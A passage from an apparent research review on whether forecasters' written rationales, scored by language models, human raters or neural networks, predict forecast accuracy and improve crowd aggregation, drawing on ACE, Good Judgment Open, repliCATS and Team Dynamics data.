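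The composite score correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters. The study built a rival score in the same way from 122 older measures, including the comparison-class program, the complexity scores and counts of words in various categories. The rival score's correlations were .06 and .39. If everything followed bell curves, which is only roughly true here, choosing the higher composite score would pick the more accurate of two forecasts 56% of the time, and the more accurate of two forecasters 67% of the time.

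Karvetski presents the markers as a method that needs only one rationale and no track record. With one rationale, the correlation is .19. The .51 comes from people who had each written rationales on at least ten questions in a season. A newcomer to a tournament who writes about ten open questions can still be scored before any of them closes, when she has no track record.

Once a forecaster has a track record, it is usually more informative than the text of her rationales. The researchers fitted the weights for the composite text score on one season and tested them on the next. Across forecasters, accuracy in the earlier season correlated with accuracy in the later one at .70 on average, compared with .55 for the composite and .57 for a measure of how much people change their forecasts at each update (smaller changes go with better accuracy). For single forecasts, the composite did better,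 at .16 compared with .13 for past accuracy. Even a forecaster with a good record can make a poor forecast, and the rationale may show whether she took trouble over it.

### Which patterns mattered

The table shows some of the larger weights. Each weight is the change in predicted accuracy when a pattern's score rises by one standard deviation and the other scores stay the same. The two columns measure accuracy on different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

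| Pattern | What the model looks for | Weight, single forecasts | Weight, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The probability fits the text | +0.023 | +0.046 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | The event is bound to happen or cannot happen | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Timing | Use of the time left before the deadline | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Teaming Agree | Agreement with a teammate's point | +0.003 | +0.025 |
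| Extreme Confidence | The event "will" or "will not" happen | −0.019 | 0 |
| Confirmation Bias | Evidence for one side, no search for the other | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Simplification Bias | A complex situation made too simple | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Forecast and Rationale Misalign | The probability does not fit the text | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Inside View | Only the case at hand, no precedents | 0 | −0.027 |

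Most of this is consistent with textbooks on judgment. Of the 36 patterns that clearly correlated with forecasters' accuracy, 34 did so in the direction the researchers had predicted. More accurate forecasters tended to give verifiable facts and concrete details, while less accurate ones tended to rely on gut feeling and vague generalities. One of the two exceptions was *Wallowing in Uncertainty*, or lamenting that a situation is too complex to forecast. Forecasters who did this were slightly more accurate (*r* = .12).

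However, the weights should not be read as advice. *Statistical Reasoning*, which includes the use of comparison classes, has a weight of only 0.001 in both columns, although comparison classes were the best predictor in the ACE analysis by Karvetski and colleagues. This is probably because *Inside View* is close to its opposite and already accounts for most of the effect. *Extreme Confidence* and *Inevitable or Impossible* are harder to explain. Their descriptions are nearly the same, yet one has the largest negative weight for single forecasts and the other has the second-largest positive weight. A forecaster who writes that something cannot possibly happen may well score on both, in which case the two weights partly cancel.

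The scoring is also less precise than a reader would expect from the names of the patterns. When GPT-4o scored all sixty patterns at once, it found *Forecast and Rationale Align* in nearly every rationale. When it scored one pattern at a time, on a sample of 500 rationales, it gave *Forecast and Rationale Misalign* the top score in 497 of them. The model apparently can't apply either pattern sensibly unless it is also shown the opposite one. This does not undermine the composite's correlation with accuracy, which held up when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (.15 for single forecasts and .54 for forecasters). But a score of 2 from the model is not enough reason to tell a forecaster that she suffers from confirmation bias.

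### Why single forecasts are hard to judge

A correlation of .19 is less weak than it looks, because the outcome of a single question is a poor measure of how good a forecast was, and even a perfect judge of forecasts would not achieve a correlation close to 1. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, and the crowd says 20%, Alice says 10%, and Bob says 30%. If the event does not happen, Alice's Brier score is better than the crowd's by 0.03 and Bob's is worse by 0.05. If it does happen, as it will one time in ten, Bob's score is better than the crowd's by 0.15 and Alice's is worse by 0.17, even though her forecast was exactly right.

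If a reader saw thousands of forecasts like these and always knew which were good, her verdicts would still correlate with the measured accuracy of single forecasts at only .32. If Alice and Bob each made ten such forecasts and she compared her verdicts with their average accuracy, the correlation would rise to .73 because much of the luck cancels out, even though she is no more perceptive. Karvetski gives the same explanation for the gap between .19 and .51. So the markers are not necessarily better at identifying good forecasters than good forecasts, and .19 may be a fair part of what anyone could achieve.

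Luck still matters to someone deciding whether to trust a single forecast. She will see one outcome, and a better-looking rationale makes that forecast only slightly more likely to be accurate.

### Bad forecasts are easier to spot than excellent ones

The researchers also sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The score therefore mainly separated the worst forecasts from the rest. Among forecasters, accuracy rose across the whole range of scores, but the largest gain was again at the bottom (0.24, compared with 0.12 in the middle and 0.08 at the top).

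Part of the reason is probably the scoring rule. If an event has a true probability *q* and the crowd says *c*, then a forecast of *p* beats the crowd on average by

(*c* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)².

The most a forecaster can gain over the crowd on average is (*c* − *q*)², which is tiny when the crowd is nearly right, but a forecaster can lose much more. If the true probability *q* is 5% and the crowd's forecast *c* is 10%, a perfect forecast gains 0.0025 on average and a forecast of 50% loses 0.20. In the ACE sample, 43% of forecasts beat the recent crowd and 48% did worse, but the average gain was −0.04 because the losses were larger than the wins. Good and excellent forecasts hardly differ in score, so no method of reading rationales could find much difference between them.

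The text probably also helps predict accuracy. Readers can easily see when a rationale contains no evidence, or when it argues for one outcome while the stated probability favors the other. They have more trouble ranking two forecasters who both cite a base rate and an argument against their own view, because the better forecast is the one that weighed them correctly, and the rationale seldom shows the weighing. Scores based on the text are therefore most useful for discarding poor forecasts, which helps a combined forecast only if the poor ones were making it less accurate.

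### How well people judge rationales

In the last season of ACE, Good Judgment showed rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a separate platform. These forecasters had already made their own forecasts on the same questions. They rated each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5 using a checklist from the project's training course, which covers topics such as comparison classes, evidence, the interests of powerful people and rare events. Karvetski analyzed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, each with at least three ratings.

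The average rating of a rationale correlated with the accuracy of its forecast at .07, compared with .23 for the composite score, which used weights from the first three seasons. Among the lowest-rated rationales, accuracy rose with the rating, from an average of −0.10 in the lowest of nine groups to −0.05 in the third-lowest. Within the middle three groups and within the top three, a higher rating made no detectable difference. Averaging over all of each forecaster's rationales raised the correlations to .40 for the ratings and .50 for the composite. With only 141 forecasters, the difference between those two correlations could be due to chance (p = .097).

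Raters liked long rationales. Their ratings correlated at .62 with the square root of the word count, which had a correlation of −.03 with accuracy in the same sample. Raters also rewarded verifiable facts (.64), which do go with accuracy. In general, they favored features associated with accuracy but gave them the wrong weights. When the researchers analyzed length and all the patterns together, length had the largest influence on ratings and almost none on accuracy. *Extreme Confidence* was the strongest sign of a bad forecast, but raters practically ignored it.

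Favoring long rationales is a smaller mistake when choosing forecasters than when choosing individual forecasts. In the main ACE sample, forecasters who usually wrote long rationales were somewhat more accurate than others (*r* = .24), but length did not help identify which individual forecasts were good. Hedging, too, can provide information about the forecaster without providing any about a given forecast.

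Raters also disagreed with one another. When two people had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, their ratings correlated at .33 on average. Cohen's κ, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was .24. When the researchers reduced the scale to "above 3" or "3 and below", pairs agreed 69% of the time, with a κ of only .12. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present, with a κ of .56, but it is easier to agree on whether a rationale contains a particular pattern than on how useful it is overall.

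This disagreement can explain very little of the low correlation with accuracy. The average rationale had about eleven ratings. If any two raters correlate at .33, the average of eleven should correlate at about .84 with the average of eleven others, because averaging cancels out most of the individual quirks. As a group, the raters had a fairly consistent idea of a good rationale, but it was not a good guide to which forecasts were accurate.

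### Was it a fair contest?

The comparison between .23 and .07 favors the language model, because the researchers gave GPT-4o the forecaster's probability along with the text, while the raters saw only the text. *Forecast and Rationale Align* has the largest positive weight in the composite score, and nobody can judge it without the probability. A rater who read that time was running out for the six-party talks could not know whether the forecaster had entered 2% or 40%. She might also miss extreme confidence if the forecaster wrote cautiously and then entered 99%. The researchers tried six other versions of the prompt, plus the version with one pattern at a time, but none of them hid the probability. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap arose because GPT-4o read the text better than the raters did, rather than because it saw the probability.

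The composite and the ratings also served different purposes. The researchers chose the composite's weights to predict accuracy in earlier seasons, while the raters had to judge usefulness against a checklist. A rationale can be useful because it mentions a fact the reader had missed, even if the writer drew the wrong conclusion from it. Finally, GPT-4o was trained on text written long after 2015, so its training data may have included the outcomes of some ACE questions, which could have affected its scores.

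The first of these objections hardly matters to an aggregator, who has the probabilities anyway and may as well let the model use them. It does matter for the more general claim that people read rationales worse than a language model does, which the ACE data cannot establish. The finding about length is more reliable, because the raters could see how long a rationale was and what it contained.

### A second dataset

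Karvetski ran a test on new questions with data from the Forecasting Research Institute's Team Dynamics experiment, using forecasts that people made alone before any team discussion. The questions closed in the summer of 2025, and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have memorized the outcomes. There were only 24 questions, but 42,809 rationales met the requirements of at least ten words and three ratings.

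These forecasters estimated quantities. Each gave a low, a middle and a high figure, meant to exceed the true value 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. The scoring rule penalizes each unit of error at a rate that depends on the direction of the miss. For the high figure, the penalty is 0.75 points per unit if the true value is above it and 0.25 if it is below. A forecaster whose high figure is 100 loses 15 points if the true value is 120 and 5 if it is 80. The researchers ranked the forecasts on each question by this score. They reworded five patterns that mentioned probabilities and otherwise applied the weights from ACE unchanged.

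| Data | Unit | Number | Composite score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, rated rationales | Forecasts | 5,190 | .23 | .07 |
| ACE, rated rationales | Forecasters | 141 | .50 | .40 |
| Team Dynamics | Forecasts | 42,809 | .16 | .19 |
| Team Dynamics | Forecasters | 2,221 | .46 | .33 |

The composite score did nearly as well as in the full ACE data, where it reached .19 and .51. This is impressive because its weights came from other people's forecasts of different events, made in a different format more than ten years earlier. The similar performance also suggests that memorized outcomes did not contribute much to the ACE result. The score was again best at finding the worst forecasts and forecasters.

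Human ratings, however, were now slightly better than the composite at judging single forecasts, and they continued to separate better from worse in the middle and at the top. Raters still favored longer rationales, and length correlated with their ratings at .53, more than any of the sixty patterns did. Among other changes, participants now rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts, which is probably closer to accuracy than a checklist is.

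The study does not report whether these raters saw the forecasts along with the rationales. If they did, they had an advantage over the ACE raters, which may explain why they did so much better. If they did not, they slightly outperformed the composite despite having less information than GPT-4o. Either way, the ACE result does not show that people are generally poor judges of a single rationale.

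The composite remained ahead at predicting forecasters' accuracy, by a wider margin than in ACE. Perhaps readers are good at noticing when a particular rationale contains a useful fact. That would help them judge one forecast but not do much to help them judge the writer's others, so the benefit would fade in an average over ten or more rationales, while the effect of habits such as ignoring precedents would remain.

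### Good reasons and good forecasts

All these findings are correlations. People who write down base rates may be more accurate because they use base rates, or because they are smarter, better informed or more interested in the question. Agreeing with a teammate (*Teaming Agree*), for example, presumably does not make a forecast accurate, but only people on teams can do it, and team members in ACE were more accurate on average. The archive includes both team members and people who worked alone, so a score can predict accuracy partly because it reflects who was on a team. When Good Judgment gave randomly chosen newcomers training in probability, Karvetski found more of the favored patterns in their rationales but no reliable gain in accuracy.

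A rationale also may not record the thinking behind the number. Forecasters leave things out because they are in a hurry or cannot put them into words, and some settle on a number first and look for reasons afterwards. In the last season of ACE, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Karvetski and colleagues found that these reports correlated at only .29 with what their program detected in the text. The program's results also predicted accuracy better than the forecasters' reports (.33 against .15). Some forecasters evidently reported using a comparison class that barely showed in their rationales, or used one without reporting it, though the program surely made mistakes too.

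An aggregator who only wants to predict accuracy does not need to solve either problem. If sloppy writing usually comes with sloppy forecasts, she can use that correlation without knowing which causes which, or whether the writers really thought what they wrote. But the correlation may not hold when the writers change. The people in ACE were mostly volunteers typing a few lines, and including a base rate or a counterargument took them some effort, so it was a sign of care. A language model can easily include both in every rationale. A developer could even paste the sixty descriptions into its instructions, and the model would produce rationales that score well whether or not its probabilities are any good.

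## Does weighting a crowd by its reasoning help?

A score that predicts accuracy may not improve a combined forecast. Averaging already cancels many individual mistakes, and low-scoring forecasts may have had little influence anyway. Testing this requires comparing an aggregation rule that uses the rationales with one that uses only the numbers.

### A network that reads the reasons

*Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (Kotamraju and Blanco, 2021) uses 441 yes-or-no questions from Good Judgment Open, with 96,664 forecasts and their rationales. The median rationale was about 23 words long. Each method had to answer Yes or No on every day a question was open, and its accuracy was the share of days on which it was right. This measure is cruder than the Brier score because it treats 51% and 99% as the same answer.

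They compared a neural network with two simple votes. The majority vote is Yes if most forecasters think Yes is more likely than No, which amounts to the median forecast being above 50%. The weighted vote gives more weight to forecasters who are more sure. If three forecasters say 99%, 45% and 45%, the majority vote is No and the weighted vote is Yes. The better-performing version of each method used every forecaster's latest forecast from the previous ten days.

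The network combines the forecasts in four steps:

1. BERT, the language model that Zong and colleagues also used, turns the question and each rationale into lists of numbers.
2. The network joins these lists to the forecaster's probability and to a marker that shows whether the forecast is from that day or earlier.
3. It goes through the forecasts one after another and keeps a running summary.
4. It turns the final summary into an answer.

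Kotamraju and Blanco trained the network on some questions and tested it on 88 others. The network has no information about who wrote each forecast, so it can't use track records. It also doesn't show how much weight it gives each forecast, so nobody can tell whether it discounts bad reasoning or only uses news mentioned in the text.

The table shows the percentage of days on which each method was right, for all days and for each quarter of a question's life.

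| Method | All days | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 77.3 | 68.8 | 73.9 | 78.0 | 87.4 |
| Weighted vote | 78.0 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 78.5 | 88.2 |
| Network, probabilities only | 78.8 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 81.1 |
| Network, probabilities and rationales | 80.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 86.2 |
| Network, probabilities, rationales and question | 81.3 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

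The full network beat the weighted vote by 3.3 points overall. It led by 6.7 points in the first quarter of a question's life but trailed by 3.5 points in the last. Kotamraju and Blanco explain that the crowd becomes more accurate as evidence arrives, but the network does not account for how far along a question is. It therefore cannot give a nearly unanimous crowd the extra weight it deserves in the last week compared with the first.

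The table suggests that rationales helped the network most in the last quarter, even though it still lost to the weighted vote there. In the first quarter, the network beat the weighted vote by 5.3 points without reading any text, perhaps because it had learned that most such questions resolve No. Adding the rationales gained it only another 0.5 points. In the last quarter, the network handled forecasts so badly without text that it fell 7.1 points behind the weighted vote. Adding the rationales recovered 5.1 of those points. Late rationales may be especially useful because forecasters often report in them that the matter is practically settled. For instance, one forecaster who gave a 99% chance of a new Italian prime minister in 2021 wrote that a substantial majority now backed Mario Draghi.

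The network with rationales beat the network without them by 2.0 points over all days, which is the fairest measure of what the rationales added. With 88 test questions, that is like getting about two more questions right from start to finish. Kotamraju and Blanco report that the gain is statistically significant, but their test apparently counts every day as a separate observation. A method's answers to the same question are mostly the same on consecutive days, so the evidence is weaker than the number of days suggests.

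They also conclude that rationales are most valuable on the hardest questions. On the hardest quarter, the full network was right on 64% of days and the weighted vote on 29%. However, they ranked difficulty by how often the votes were wrong, so the votes were bound to do badly there, and a coin toss would also have beaten 29%. On the other three quarters, the network did 5 to 9 points worse than the weighted vote. An aggregator cannot use the network only for the hard questions, because she does not know in advance which ones the crowd will get wrong.

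To see what made rationales unreliable, Kotamraju and Blanco read 400 from days when the network was wrong, half from correct forecasts and half from wrong ones.

| Feature of the rationale | With wrong forecasts | With correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter than 20 words | 78% | 65% |
| No logical argument | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Refers to an earlier forecast | 31.5% | 16% |
| Poor spelling or grammar, or not in English | 24.5% | 14.5% |
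| Generic argument | 16% | 14.5% |

The best warning sign of a wrong forecast was a reference to an earlier forecast, such as "Returning to initial forecast", but even this was weak. In an even mix of correct and wrong forecasts, 66% of those with such a reference would be wrong, so an aggregator who threw them all out would lose about one correct forecast for every two wrong ones removed.

### Selecting forecasts and selecting forecasters

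Karvetski used scores on the sixty Explanation Quality Markers to decide which forecasts to keep, a simpler rule than training a network to combine everything. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on each question in the last three seasons of the ACE tournament, if all thirty arrived within two weeks of the question opening. They ranked the thirty by an indicator, kept the best twenty or ten, and compared the Brier score of the mean or median of those forecasts with that of the mean or median of all thirty.

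The indicators included the composite text score of the single rationale, the forecaster's average composite text score over the season, her accuracy in the previous season, and the length of the rationale. Two more indicators were scores built from older text-analysis methods, one for the single rationale and one for the forecaster.

Ranking people worked better than ranking forecasts. The clearest gains came from keeping the forecasters with the best past accuracy or the best text scores, and the older forecaster score also helped in several cases. Ranking individual forecasts by the text scores of their rationales did little, especially when the researchers took the median. The pattern was the same when they raised or removed the minimum number of questions a forecaster had to have answered. The main sample alone involved 24 comparisons, and one or two would look significant by chance,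 so the general pattern is more convincing than any one result.

The single-rationale score was among the least useful indicators for improving the crowd, which is surprising because it was the best predictor of how accurate a single forecast would be. It did slightly better than the forecaster's past accuracy and clearly better than her season-long text score (a correlation of .16 compared with .11).

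One reason is that the score mostly identifies bad forecasts, and the median already limits their effect. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, and nine forecasters say 5%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 20%, 60% and 90%. The last two forecasters were careless, as their rationales show. The table gives the mean and median with and without those two forecasts, and how far each one's expected Brier score is above the best possible.

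| Forecasts kept | Mean | Added to Brier score | Median | Added to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 25.6% | 0.0242 | 12% | 0.0004 |
| Without the careless two | 11.4% | 0.0002 | 10% | 0 |

Removing the careless forecasts improves the mean's score by 0.024 and the median's by 0.0004. If one of the two careless forecasts had been 1% instead of 60%, removing both would not have changed the median. In the ACE data, using the single-rationale score barely improved even the mean, so the bad forecasts there were probably less extreme than these, or missed in both directions and partly cancelled out.

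Discarding forecasts also leaves more random error in the average, because a smaller group cancels out less of it. Suppose thirty forecasts all lean 10 percentage points too high, and each also has its own random error with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The shared lean adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score of their mean, and the random errors add only 0.0225 ÷ 30, or about 0.0008. If only ten forecasts are kept, the random errors add about 0.0023, so the smaller group is better only if its shared lean is below about 9.2 points.

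In a crowd of thirty, most of the random error has therefore already cancelled out, and the remaining error is mainly shared by its members. This may explain why selecting people helped. Someone who habitually ignores precedents or considers only one side will tend to make the same mistakes as others with that habit, and a season-long score can identify her. A bad rationale on one question is more likely to accompany a random error, which the rest of the crowd would mostly cancel out anyway.

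### Problems with the test

An aggregator working during the season could not have computed the text scores that Karvetski used. The researchers took the weights for the patterns from the previous season, but averaged each forecaster's pattern scores over the whole current season. A forecaster's score for a question that opened in the autumn therefore depended partly on rationales she wrote the following spring. Those later rationales do not reveal the answer, but they make the estimate of her habits more precise than it could have been at the time. Past accuracy had no such advantage because it was measured entirely in the previous season.

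The score also reflected how active a forecaster was, not just what they wrote. When fitting it, the researchers included the number of questions a forecaster had answered in the season. They also counted unanswered questions as average performance when measuring accuracy, so a better-than-average forecaster who answered many questions got a higher accuracy figure than an equally good one who answered few. Active forecasters tend to be more accurate anyway. Part of the gain may therefore have come from picking active people rather than good reasoners.

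Finally, everyone in the main test already had a track record of at least five scored questions from the previous season, but a text score should be most useful for people without one. The version of the test without participation requirements included newcomers, and forecaster scores again gave the largest gains, but it too used rationales from the whole season. A fairer test would score each newcomer only on rationales she wrote before the question opened.

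### Counting an expert's reasons

Tournaments produce many past results, which offer an alternative to text scores for weighting forecasters. Experts who come together for a single study often have no comparable record. In the repliCATS project, part of a program run by the US military's research agency DARPA, participants predict whether findings in the social and behavioral sciences would hold up if someone repeated the study. In *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) used one of the project's workshops to compare 21 ways of combining such forecasts.

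The workshop took place in the Netherlands in July 2019. Twenty-five participants, mostly postgraduate students and early-career researchers, judged 25 findings that other teams had already tried to replicate, about half of them successfully. Each participant privately gave a probability with reasons, saw the others' probabilities and reasons, discussed them, and then privately gave a second probability, which was used in the aggregation.

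One of the rules gave more weight to people who offered more distinct reasons. Analysts coded the reasons in the comments using a detailed manual, so a long comment that repeated one point counted as one reason. A variant also gave extra weight to people who used different reasons for different findings. There was some reason to expect this to work, because a preliminary analysis of the same data had found that participants who gave more distinct reasons were more accurate on average.

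The two rules nevertheless did badly on the Brier score relative to the other methods, and were mediocre on the other three measures of quality. Nearly all the methods performed alike, so the two rules were not far behind. Among 15 methods that did not use the written reasons, average Brier scores ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15. (The paper's formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so always answering 50% would score 0.5 rather than the usual 0.25.) Hanea and colleagues consider differences this small insufficient for a firm ranking, particularly with 25 findings.

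An example shows why such weights change so little. Suppose half of the experts give two reasons each and forecast 60% on average, while the other half give four reasons each and forecast 70%. The ordinary mean is 65%. Weighting experts by their number of reasons gives the second group twice the weight of the first, which raises the mean to 66.7%. Counting reasons can make a large difference only when experts who give many reasons disagree strongly with those who give few.

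Hanea and colleagues suspect that the setting was partly responsible, because participants could talk face to face and may not have typed everything they said. Another likely cause is the discussion itself, since participants heard each other's reasons before giving their second probability. Someone who thought of only one reason herself could still use five, so the number of reasons she typed was a poor measure of how many her forecast relied on.

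The method that did best overall, extremizing the mean, used no text, though Hanea and colleagues chose how strongly to extremize partly by using the known outcomes. The plain mean and the median were both among the worst performers on the workshop data, so the median is not a safe choice everywhere. Hanea and colleagues suggest that a participant who still holds an unusual view after a discussion may have a good reason for it, and that view has little effect on the median. In that case, reading the participant's reason would be more useful than counting how many reasons they gave.

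### Text scores and track records

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) contrasts one-size-fits-all methods, such as simple averaging, with customized methods that require data on past performance. A text score requires less than the customized methods, because the past outcomes needed to decide how much each text pattern should count can be those of other people's forecasts.

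An aggregator should start with forecasters' track records if they exist. Track records predicted later accuracy better than the text did, and they were one of the two best indicators in the selection test even though the text score had the advantage of current data. Karvetski ranked forecasters by one indicator at a time, so the test does not show whether combining text with track records works better than using track records alone. Trying the combination would cost little, since scoring all the rationales in the main ACE sample cost about $400, or less than a cent each.

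Track records are often missing, however. Everyone starts without one, some websites let people forecast anonymously, and outside experts may answer only a few questions in their lives. An organizer can give experts seed questions, whose answers she knows or will soon know, and weight the experts by their results. Hanea and colleagues explain that organizers often avoid this for probabilities because a single yes-or-no outcome is so noisy that measuring skill takes many more questions than it does for estimates of quantities, and the experts get tired. The evidence that performance weights beat equal weights also comes from studies of quantities, so it may not apply to the probability of an event. The workshop instead offered an optional quiz on statistics and research methods, but scores correlated only weakly with accuracy.

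In those cases, the realistic alternative to a text score is equal weighting. The gains in the ACE test make a text score worth trying, especially for someone who combines forecasts by taking the mean, but the score should draw on several rationales from each person rather than one. As outcomes arrive, the weighting can gradually shift from the text score to each person's track record.

### When forecasters write for the score

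The forecasters in these studies had no reason to write for an algorithm. The ACE leaderboard ranked them by accuracy, and nobody on Good Judgment Open knew that a neural network would later analyze their comments. If a website announced that it would give better-looking rationales more weight, or paid for them, people would write differently.

Suppose half of the forecasters are careful, and 80% of careful forecasters and 30% of careless ones mention both a base rate and an argument against their own view. A forecaster who mentions both then has a 73% chance of being careful. Once everyone knows that these features count, the shares might rise to 90% and 80%, and that chance would fall to 53%. Omitting either feature would still suggest carelessness, but only 15% of forecasters would do so, down from 45%, and the score would barely help distinguish careful from careless forecasters among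 the other 85%.

In the ACE experiment with probability training, rationales changed in this way without any intention to deceive. Karvetski found that the 214 newcomers who received training wrote longer rationales than the 199 who didn't, averaging 42.5 words compared with 29, and scored higher on five patterns, including *Statistical Reasoning* and *Fact Based*. The two groups' accuracy was practically the same (−0.12 and −0.13 on a scale where 0 is average, p = .89). The trained group looked more accurate in the first of the three seasons, but the difference could easily have been chance. These people had learned a recommended way to reason and presumably tried to use it. Someone who only wanted their rationale to score higher could produce the same text with less effort, or have a chatbot write it.

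An aggregator can make this harder by keeping the scoring rule secret, refitting it every season, and checking the facts in each rationale. Fact-checking would at least make it risky to invent base rates. A track record also exposes people who write well but forecast badly. But it takes time to build, and text scores matter most before it exists, so a newcomer who games the score could benefit for months. Someone who can open a new account whenever the old one has a bad record could keep benefiting indefinitely.

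Scoring rationales may also make honest forecasters less informative. In the Good Judgment Open data, references to earlier forecasts were a sign of unreliability, so a rule trained on that data would probably penalize them. But a forecaster who admits that she copied the market price helps the aggregator avoid counting that price twice. If the admission reduces her weight or pay, she will delete it and write three general reasons instead. Her score will go up, and the aggregator will treat the copied price as independent evidence. The payment scheme of Srinivasan and colleagues avoids this particular incentive because it pays for how much a report improves the combined forecast, not for the style of the rationale.

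## Experiments in which people write and read reasons

Forecasters in tournaments usually decide for themselves how much to write and whose comments to read, so tournament archives cannot show whether writing or reading reasons made anyone more accurate. An experiment can show this if only what people write or read changes, but in most large experiments on forecasters, other things also changed.

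### Does having to give reasons improve the writer's forecast?

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the cleanest test, though it used general-knowledge questions rather than forecasts. Participants chose between two answers and stated the probability that their choice was right. People are usually overconfident on such questions. For example, only 75% of the answers they call 90% certain might be right. In the first experiment, some participants had to list reasons for and against both answers before choosing, which made them markedly better calibrated. In the second, participants chose an answer and then wrote a reason supporting it, a reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason did not improve calibration, but writing a reason against did.

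The likely explanation is that people who have settled on an answer look mainly for evidence in its favor, so they learn nothing new from one more supporting reason. Most rationales consist largely of supporting reasons. If the result carries over to forecasting, asking people to justify their probabilities will do little to improve their accuracy, but asking them why they might be wrong could help.

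How much forecasters could gain from writing down a reason against their view depends on how overconfident they are. In the ACE tournament, forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average, and by about 1 point among those who had both training and a team. Correcting a uniform excess of 3 points would improve the Brier score by 0.0009, which is negligible. But forecasters who were certain were much more overconfident than the average. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time. Saying 100% when the true probability is 70% adds 0.09 to a forecaster's expected Brier score. Forecasters who do this would benefit most from having to write down a reason against their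 view.

Good Judgment tested a broader requirement in the last season of ACE, from August 2014 to June 2015, with 1,850 participants and up to 137 questions. It gave everyone in the main part of the experiment the same 90-minute training course, then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. One group, accountable for outcomes, was scored only on the accuracy of its forecasts. Another, accountable for process, was scored on how its members worked and how well they explained their forecasts. A hybrid group received both scores with equal weight. Within each condition, some people worked alone and others in teams of 13.

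The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from four activities that had gone with accuracy in earlier seasons:

- making more forecasts per question;
- including more links in each rationale;
- clicking on more of the news stories on the site;
- writing more of the longer comments that explained a forecast.

Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which activities counted. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the rationales were. Karvetski later analyzed these ratings. Good Judgment told the process group that bad luck on a question could not lower their scores, and sent them examples of well-written rationales.

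Earlier laboratory research had mostly favored process accountability. People who expected others to judge them only on results tended to stick with failing investments, think in less complex ways and make worse decisions. But those experiments typically lasted one session and used tasks with known right answers, so participants had little chance to learn from results.

The process group did worst in the tournament. The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast. ACE used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so scores on yes-or-no questions are twice the usual figure.

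| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

The gap between the accuracy and process groups was a statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations. Among individuals, the gap was smaller, about 0.02, and it disappeared when the researchers measured error by distance rather than squared distance. The two groups did equally well on questions that opened early in the season, but the accuracy group did better on later ones.

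People in all three groups could write rationales, so this result does not show that writing reasons makes forecasts worse. Good Judgment varied the reward and the feedback that came with it. The process group learned how questions turned out but did not get detailed feedback on their Brier scores until the season ended. They had less incentive to be accurate and less information about how to improve, which would also explain why the gap grew.

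The hybrid group is the more useful comparison for someone considering requiring good explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Its members were individually about as accurate as those held accountable only for accuracy, so the added requirement did not detectably harm their accuracy, nor did it improve it. In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate, but rewarding people for good process did not make them more accurate.

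The average forecast of a group that was not held accountable for anything scored 0.41. Lack of accountability may not explain that score, because Good Judgment did not randomly assign people to this group from the main pool. It recruited them through press coverage, asked less of them at entry and gave them no training. A side comparison suggests that training was not the cause, since forecasters held accountable for accuracy scored 0.28 with training and 0.27 without it. The people in the group may still have differed from those in the main pool. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports that holding people accountable generally did not improve their judgments on politically charged tasks or tasks with a large element of chance, and sometimes made them worse.

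No experiment of this size has compared forecasters who must write a rationale with otherwise identical forecasters who only enter a number. The laboratory result suggests that what forecasters must write matters more than whether they must write anything.

### What teams add

People usually cite Good Judgment's team experiments as evidence that forecasters benefit from one another's reasons. In the first season of ACE, Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 members with its own website. They also varied the training people received, which produced nine groups averaging 177 people each. A separate set of participants traded in prediction markets. Eighty-five questions counted toward the scores.

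People who saw others' numbers were more accurate than those who worked alone, and team members were more accurate still. Both differences are highly significant. The table gives Brier scores on ACE's scale for questions that stayed open at least a month, averaged over the three kinds of training.

| First-season condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
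| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| In a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

In the first week, teams were only about 0.01 better than people who saw the crowd's numbers, but the gap then grew to about 0.05. If the main benefit came from arguments about how to approach a question, such as which past cases are relevant, much of the benefit should appear early. The growing gap fits better with teammates sharing news and reminding one another to update. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because discussions also take time to develop. In the second season, untrained teams beat untrained individuals from the first week (0.38 against 0.46), but by then no group saw only the crowd's numbers.

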